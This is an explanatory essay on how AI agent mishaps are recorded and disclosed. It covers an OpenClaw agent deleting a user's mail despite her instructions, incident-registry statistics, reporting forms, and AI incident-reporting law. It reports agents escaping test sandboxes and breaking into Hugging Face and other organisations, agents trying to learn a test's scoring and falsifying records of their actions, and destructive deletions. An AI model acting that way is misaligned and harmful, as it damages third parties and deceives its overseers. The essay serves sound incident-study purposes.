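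This is fast and covers many languages, but it misses any mishap that no journalist writes about. The clustering also goes wrong when several stories about one product break at once. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), recorded five days after Yue's post, combines deleted emails and hard-drive data with a security flaw that let malicious websites take over people's agents. It draws on five articles from Chinese-language outlets. One of them, an interview about robots, is marked in the monitor's own notes as reporting no incident.

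That record doesn't name Yue, but it describes an agent deleting emails until someone intervened, which matches her account. Her mishap already has a separate record. Researchers who counted both records would probably count the mishap twice, and those looking for attacks on agents would find an accident among them.

The OECD's record of her incident also omits the most useful part of her account, the role of compaction. It attributes the deletion to an agent that ignored a safety rule, so another OpenClaw user would learn that the product is dangerous but not that compaction can remove an instruction given in the chat. The OECD plans to let people submit incidents themselves, which would help if the form had fields for details that news reports leave out.

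### How the Agent Incident Registry builds its records

The Agent Incident Registry covers systems that use tools or act with delegated authority, and leaves out chatbots that merely say something offensive. To build it, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, and a curator reviewed those that had similar titles or shared an identifier, source or quotation. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

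The team adds a case to the registry only if it has retrieved a source and can quote, word for word, a passage that establishes the event. Kumar and colleagues keep another 52 leads in quarantine, outside the statistics, because they had no retrievable source. The rule prevents curators from adding cases from memory or from a search engine's summary. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent errors in the source. Both Goldman's statement that Yue's agents had deleted her "entire inbox" and Yue's own, narrower account would satisfy the rule.

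One curator labelled the records, and a second person checked all 487. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the check would catch slips but doesn't measure how often two people labelling independently would agree.

The registry's most useful distinction is between realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, and demonstrated capability, where a researcher showed that harm was possible. The two are strongly related to how an event became public:

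| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (someone observed an attack or attempted attack) | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure (no attacker supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure (someone reported a weakness in a product) | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

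Only 5 of the 92 safety failures caused no harm. Agents probably have far more near misses than that, and the registry accepts them, so the most likely explanation is that people rarely publish them.

### Why 24 per cent is not a risk

Kumar and colleagues' main figure for realised harm is 24 per cent, or 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. This share of records is easy to misread as the chance that an agent, or an agent failure, hurts somebody. Of the 336, 242 are disclosures or demonstrations, in which researchers normally stop before anyone gets hurt. Only three of those involved realised harm, compared with 78 of the other 94.

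The 24 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and harm had been just as rare in them, the share would have fallen to about 15 per cent without any agent behaving differently. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share to 31 per cent, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. Calculating a risk rate would also require the number of agent runs, which the registry doesn't have.

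The figures on autonomy can mislead in the same way. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of the records about assistants and 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous systems, but the two groups contain different mixes of records. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Among safety failures alone, all four involving assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems. These records therefore aren't strong evidence for keeping a person in charge, though autonomy may well make agents more dangerous.

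Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells agent-security products. Such a company benefits when agents look dangerous, and decisions about what to collect and how to label it leave some room for bias. Kumar and colleagues attach warnings to the 24 per cent figure, which is reassuring because an advertiser would have omitted them. It is less reassuring that the independent process they plan for correcting records wasn't operating when they froze the data. A vendor who disputed a record therefore had to appeal to a company that sells protection against such failures.

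### A gap in how people test agents

Even without a denominator, the registry can show which kinds of failure a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The benchmark combines 17 tools a user might give an agent with 62 attacks, for a total of 1,054 cases. Every case involves an attacker, whereas the registry has 92 failures without one. An agent could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete an inbox because it had lost an instruction.

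InjecAgent is meant to test attacks, so this limit is not a mistake in the benchmark. But a buyer may take a good score as evidence that the agent is safe to leave alone with company data. Kumar and colleagues audited only this benchmark, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that researchers sometimes test agents without an attacker.

Kumar and colleagues classify 44 of these 92 failures as involving physical systems, such as self-driving cars, that don't use generative AI. Only 38 involve a generative system that acted by itself, and 34 of those caused harm. That is enough to show that the gap is real, but it is a small collection to design a whole set of tests from.

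Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap by varying the workload, system state, permissions and means of recovery. The best-known mishaps include an example of each. Yue's agent had to handle a much larger inbox than before, Alexey Grigorev's found an outdated state file, and Jer Crane's found a token with broader permissions than its owner realised. Grigorev's and Crane's backups also disappeared along with the data. A tester could recreate any of these conditions on a disposable machine.

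The registry is much weaker on permissions. Its field for the access that an agent's tools had is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources also don't establish whether a safeguard held. Some public accounts, including Crane's, do describe permissions, so better coding might fill in a few of the blanks. But most people leave permissions out of their accounts, so curators usually can't record them.

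### What investigators need to know

Ezell and colleagues worked out what a good report should contain by asking what evidence would test each possible cause of an incident. They group the causes into three domains, which the table applies to Yue's mishap.

| Domain | What it covers | Possible cause in Yue's case | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, the developer's standing instructions, the scaffold | The scaffold's summary dropped her instruction | OpenClaw's developers |
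| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A much larger inbox, and permission to delete mail | Yue |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out | The model had the instruction but didn't follow it | The model's developer |

The domains form a causal chain, in which problems with the system and its context lead to a cognitive error and the error leads to harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. The scheme's main practical benefit is that each domain corresponds to someone who can fix problems in it. A report that covers only one domain will probably leave the people responsible for the others with nothing to fix.

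To tell these causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want reports to include:

- the relevant parts of the activity log, with private information removed
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it, with settings such as how much randomness the model used
- each tool's name and version, what it let the agent do, and what credentials it needed

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the more sensitive material, including full logs and records of changes to the system, for investigators who ask. But when they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, so a user who waited two months to report a mishap might find the best evidence gone. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing.

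Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements for reports on security incidents. They emphasize more than Ezell and colleagues do what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task to whom, and what several agents said to one another. These details help an investigator find where an attacker got in. Most people reporting an ordinary mishap can skip the delegation chain and the communication protocols, unless several agents were working together.

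Their most useful idea for ordinary mishaps is to record what an agent could do separately from what it did. A report should list the tools the agent had and the tools it used, as well as the autonomy its settings allowed and the autonomy it exercised. For example, Grigorev's settings let his agent skip permission requests, but he had agreed to the command that caused the damage.

Pustozerova and colleagues also include the authentication tokens the agent used. An ordinary report should cover tokens too, since Crane's database was lost through one. It should only describe what the token could do, because publishing the token itself would give strangers the same access.

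### Yue's account as a structured report

The table below puts Yue's account into the fields that suit an ordinary mishap. "Known" means that she stated it or her screenshot shows it, whether or not anyone else has confirmed it. "Inferred" means that the entry depends on further reasoning, by her or by others. Her instruction began "Check this inbox too", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

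| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 or 23 February 2026 (sources differ) | Known |
| Instruction | Check this inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for approval | Known |
| Agent | OpenClaw on a Mac mini, with messages sent over WhatsApp | Known |
| Agent's version | Earlier than 2026.2.24 | Inferred |
| Model | | Missing |
| Other instructions in force | | Missing |
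| Permissions | Could move Gmail messages to the trash or archive | Inferred |
| Autonomy allowed | Could act on mail without a technical approval step | Inferred |
| Autonomy exercised | Ran one command after another without approval | Known |
| Earlier use | Weeks of good results on a test inbox | Known |
| Number of earlier tasks | | Missing |
| What had changed | A much larger inbox | Known |
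| Attempts to stop it | Three messages, then killing the processes | Known |
| Whether the messages reached the model | | Missing |
| Attacker | None | Inferred |
| Cause | Compaction dropped the instruction | Inferred |
| Mail affected | Hundreds of messages, by the agent's own estimate | Inferred |
| Mail lost for good | | Missing |
| Full trace | | Missing |

Seven of the 19 fields are known, six are inferred and six are missing. Yue could probably have filled in three of the missing six within minutes: the model's name, a rough number of earlier tasks, and whether any mail was permanently lost. The other three would have taken considerable work.

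Writing the account out this way also raises questions that are easy to miss in the story. The word "too" in her instruction suggests that she was extending an existing arrangement from the test inbox. If the agent was free to delete mail there, that permission may have carried over, and compaction would then be only part of the explanation. The absence of an attacker is also an inference. An inbox is full of text written by strangers, and without the trace nobody can rule out that an email contained an instruction to the agent, though this is unlikely and Yue reported nothing of the kind.

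AI Investigations' guide *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) found no published investigation of Yue's mishap as of June 2026. It warns that stopping an agent can destroy evidence, and recommends revoking its credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and killing it only as a last resort. That order might also have been quicker for Yue, who may have been able to revoke the agent's access to her Google account from her phone instead of running to the Mac mini.

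Marking fields as inferred or missing prevents the errors that appeared in retellings of her case. The OECD's record, for example, presents the agent's estimate of "hundreds" as a fact. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviews more than 750 incidents, finds that some uncertainty is unavoidable in documenting incidents. A form with only blank boxes encourages people to guess, and later readers can't tell which entries are guesses.

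### A form that takes a few minutes

Few people will fill in 19 fields right after their agent has deleted something, so the form below has seven questions. The sample answers, from an invented case, total fewer than 100 words, so most people could complete the form in five or ten minutes.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What did you ask the agent to do? | Rename the photos in one folder |
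| What did it do instead? | Deleted 212 photos it took for duplicates |
| Did you get everything back? | All but nine, from last week's backup |
| Which agent and model were you using, and when? | Agent X 2.1 with Model Y, on 3 May |
| What could it reach, and what was supposed to stop it? | The whole drive; I had told it in the chat to keep every file |
| How often had it done this before, and what was different this time? | About 30 folders without trouble; this was the first with edited copies |
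| Have you kept the log? | Yes, and I can share it with the names removed |

The fifth question is the most important one to keep, because permissions are what other users can most easily change.

The form leaves out the model's settings, the versions of individual tools, the agent's written reasoning, the contents of its memory, and the exact order of events. Without these, an engineer may be unable to reproduce the failure or tell whether the model or the scaffold caused it. The last question is about the log because someone who has saved it can supply most of these details later if a vendor or researcher gets in touch.

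The form deliberately has no question about the cause. People who have just had a mishap can rarely know why it happened, and readers soon treat a guess in a box marked "cause" as established fact. The person reporting can still mention a theory when describing what the agent did.

Both edited registries normally require a web address, so a practitioner would have to publish the answers somewhere stable, such as a personal site or a public bug report, and then submit the link. The Agent Incident Registry (2026) promises a permanent number for each record it admits, so others can keep citing the case even when the event has several names.

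### Do forms put people off?

The obvious objection to all this is that forms deter people. A post takes two minutes and brings sympathy, while a form feels like homework. Nobody seems to have tested how the length of an AI incident form affects the number of people who complete it, but existing forms and proposals differ enormously in what they demand:

| Form or proposal | What the reporter supplies |
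|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | A link, a description of up to 2,000 characters and a contact address |
| AI Incident Database | Nine fields, mostly copied from the source |
| Pustozerova and colleagues' list | 17 elements, some of which are complete logs |
| OECD's common reporting framework | Up to 29 criteria |

The last two suit different reporters. Perset and colleagues wrote the OECD's criteria for governments that want information they can compare across countries. A company with a legal team can complete a long form, but an individual faced with 29 criteria would probably give up.

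The form in Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* (2026) can be short because curators retrieve the source, find the quotation and fill in the coded fields themselves. This saves reporters work, but curators can't add information that the source lacks, so the registry's field for tool access is empty. A short form therefore has to ask for the few facts that curators can't look up.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the length of a report form isn't the main deterrent. NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation reports a month, even though people have to describe the event in their own words. When hospital staff didn't report harm, it was mostly because they hadn't thought of it as something to report, and a shorter form wouldn't have changed that. Neither case isolates the effect of length. Pilots also get legal protection for reporting, whereas people who run agents get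 nothing.

Replacing written answers with tick-boxes would save time, but the form would miss new kinds of failure. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* describes how a 1970 US law made banks file a highly structured report on any transaction above $10,000. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering the report, and a later amendment added a second one with free-text fields. People who report agent failures aren't trying to evade anyone, but those failures also change faster than a list of boxes. A form designed in 2023 is unlikely to have included a box for "lost an instruction during compaction".

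The best way to get long reports from busy people is to have software write most of each report. Ezell and colleagues point out that many software packages already prompt users to send diagnostic information after a problem, and agent developers could do the same. An agent's scaffold can record the model, versions, settings and tools, which are most of the fields that the seven questions leave out. The user would still have to check the report before sending it.

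## What companies disclose and what the law requires

A user whose agent drafts a diagnostic report decides alone whether to send it. When a company's own agents cause harm, lawyers and executives help decide what to tell the public, occasionally subject to legal requirements. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of break-ins their agents committed during tests of hacking ability. Both companies had full traces and employed the people who trained the models, so they could have told the public far more than Summer Yue could about her inbox.

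### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had meant to keep its test agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and, mainly between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and publicly admitted this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

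Disclosing an incident one day after discovering it is very fast, but the discovery itself was slow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that as early as late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what these observations meant. Measuring disclosure time from the date of discovery can therefore make a company that monitors badly look prompt.

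OpenAI's first statement explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers, but outside investigators later concluded that the attack's main aim was to learn how the test was scored. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. It had labelled its findings preliminary, so these changes are not evidence of bad faith. But Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security expert Marcus Hutchins calling the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

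OpenAI's full 37-page report followed on 26 August. Forlini points out that it omits the agents' prompt and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, includes code and evidence from its systems. Without the prompt, other companies can't judge how much the instructions contributed to the break-in. But OpenAI did publish some embarrassing facts that others can use. It already had software for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

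### What METR could check

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had found in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

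OpenAI set the limits on what METR could examine and publish. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public report, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise.

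METR therefore checked how the agents behaved, but not why nobody acted on the signs from May. A customer or regulator would probably care more about the second question, and the public has only OpenAI's account to answer it.

METR also wrote that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be lenient. METR has since urged companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

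### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

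This is good evidence that disclosure helps third parties. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched, and those organisations might never have learned that someone had been in their systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model.

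Anthropic's July account was quick and partly wrong. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in how the models behaved. It listed four differences from OpenAI's case, all favourable to Anthropic. Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although the tests ran in a partner's environment.

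In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. One model kept attacking in most reruns even after researchers made the evidence clearer. The company wrote that it should have avoided "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". It had made this mistake even though it had every trace available, and it blamed its wish to disclose quickly. Users make the same mistake when they publish an agent's confession.

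The first search had also missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It could do this only because it had kept the records. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A company that kept them only that long could have deleted its January logs by August.

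Anthropic has not named the victims and has published the transcript of only one incident. In July it said it was withholding the rest to protect the organisations affected. No outsider had verified its July account. Anthropic later signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which can be extended. METR may see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and interview employees, and Anthropic will let those employees share confidential information. As written, these terms are considerably broader than OpenAI's.

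### When the press gets there first

Amazon left it to others to disclose a failure involving Kiro, its coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that an Amazon cloud service had been disrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon publicly attributed the event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It described the event as very limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one region, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related outage. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

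The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. An agent can choose a destructive action and also hold permissions that nobody should have given it, as Jer Crane's did. Amazon insisted on one cause, which defended its product but told other users little about how to avoid the same failure. A public postmortem in December could have covered both causes, and people would have been more likely to believe the company.

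| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between the company's finding the cause and the public's hearing of it | One day | Six days for the first three incidents | About two months after the outage |
| Who told the public | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had announced the attack | Anthropic | The press |
| Outside check | METR and Redwood Research, within set dates | None at first; METR engaged later | None published |
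| Main things withheld | The prompt, code and most of the agents' reasoning | Victims' names and most transcripts | The trace and the internal review |

### Who must report, and when

None of these companies seems to have published because a law required it. Four sets of rules deal specifically with AI incidents at the companies that build the systems, though New York's rules are not yet in force.

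| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | No automatic publication |
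| EU code for general-purpose models, Commitment 9 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 |
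| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models, to the state | Much as in California, including a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Annual reports from a state oversight office |

Article 73 already applies, but it may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to take effect. Those rules include the test for what counts as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone must report before then. The code is voluntary, but it details a binding duty in the act to report serious incidents without undue delay. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject.

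California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage
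- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last kind doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The text is less clear than that, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, and METR found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI could still answer that the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring system and that this did not materially raise catastrophic risk. A company that has to decide how such a clause applies to itself will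 usually conclude that it need not report.

The EU code might have covered the attack as a cybersecurity breach, although OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. If OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, the public might not know.

New York will give companies a stricter deadline of 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The article adds that companies there must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one definitely has. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the law in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

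### Where a lost inbox falls

Yue's mishap meets none of these thresholds. She was neither the provider of a high-risk system nor the developer of a frontier model. Nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. The few hundred messages affected may still be in the trash, and losing them would fall far short of serious harm to property, let alone $1 billion in damage. The losses of Crane's and Alexey Grigorev's databases did much more damage, but they would not have qualified under SB 53 either.

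California's hotline for the public would not have helped her either. The emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

Older laws cover smaller incidents. Under the EU's data protection regulation, accidental loss of personal data can count as a breach. A company whose agent wipes European customers' records may have to tell the regulator within 72 hours, and also the customers if the risk to them is high. The regulation exempts purely personal activity, so it would not apply to someone whose agent deleted only their own private mail. A company's breach report would concern the data, so the regulator might never learn which permissions the agent had.

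OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web reports that the change would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not an ordinary user's mishap. Minor mishaps should probably stay outside such laws, because reports of every deleted folder would overwhelm a state office. The public will therefore still depend on voluntary reports to learn about them.

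### What binds an employee

Many of those volunteers are employees, and their employers' confidentiality terms usually cover both the trace and the incident, whoever made the mistake. Removing customers' names from a report doesn't always help, because a customer can recognise its own outage from the date and the software.

The risk of a lawsuit makes employers even more cautious. In American courts, a statement that an employee makes about their own work while still employed can often be used as evidence against the employer. An engineer who posts "I gave the agent far too much access" may therefore be making an admission on the company's behalf. Companies take the same risk with their own reports. OpenAI wrote that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, which is a statement a plaintiff would want to quote. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack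 was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Whistleblower law gives little protection to people who report their own mishaps. According to CalMatters (2025), SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Legislature analysis. The protection covers warnings about catastrophic danger or violations of the act that go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not posts on X or conversations with outside researchers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act has no whistleblower protection.

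An engineer whose agent deleted a test database has usually not uncovered a violation, so whistleblower law usually wouldn't protect a report about it. Even when the law does protect the report, the employer can generally still discipline the engineer for the original mistake, as long as that isn't a pretext for punishing the report. SB 53 has no equivalent to the waiver that pilots get for reporting to NASA, which also covers the mistake.

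Employees are safest with written permission that specifies what they may say and to whom, because permission to discuss "the incident" might not cover sharing the agent's trace.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

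The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The case is weak evidence about what happens to people who admit their own mishaps, since neither side says the dispute was about such an admission. The public also can't tell what information the researchers shared or which rules covered it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many employees have spoken to evaluators without trouble, so outsiders can't estimate how often doing so leads to trouble.

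If Korbak's account is right, working with an outside evaluator as part of the job doesn't settle what an employee may tell it. If OpenAI's is right, employees can misjudge the limits badly enough to lose their jobs. Under either account, a cautious colleague would say less. Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses this problem by expressly permitting employees to share confidential information, but it covers only one investigation.

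### Should companies have to report?

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that disclosure wouldn't depend on anyone being brave enough to volunteer it. When KQED covered the break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the other developers had had none or had kept them secret. If reporting were compulsory, silence would be more informative, because a company that said nothing would either have no reportable incidents or be breaking the law. Compulsory reporting would also protect candid companies from looking worse than secretive ones. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

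Opponents expect companies to write as little as the law allows. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use. A lawyer could complete it in one paragraph without mentioning permissions, safeguards or missed warnings. OpenAI's voluntary report has gaps but is much more useful than that paragraph would be.

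Short deadlines also produce mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to correct accounts they published within about a week of discovering what had happened, and New York will allow three days. California lets developers file amended reports, which reduces the problem as long as nobody treats an honest correction as proof that the original report was dishonest.

A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the date of discovery, so a company that never searches its transcripts never has to file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs $1 million and saves a company $3 million on average by exposing weaknesses, for a net gain of $2 million. If the search also has a 40 per cent chance of finding an incident, and reporting one costs $6 million in lawsuits and lost business, the expected cost of reporting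 is $2.4 million, and the company should expect to lose $400,000 by searching. Anthropic searched voluntarily, but a company with less money or a worse record might decide not to.

A duty to monitor would deal with this better than a duty to report alone, and OpenAI's proposal for California includes a monitoring duty. OpenAI's motives may be mixed, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Critics quoted by The Next Web point out that the company opposed an earlier version of the law, and that warnings about dangerous models also advertise how capable they are.

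On balance, the case for compulsory reporting by large developers is stronger, provided that the law requires them to report only that an incident happened, when, and whom it harmed. A company can state these facts within days, and a regulator can check them. A compulsory report is unlikely to give a good explanation of why the incident happened. To explain that, investigators need traces, time and employees who are free to talk, and they shouldn't have to rely on the company to invite them to investigate again.
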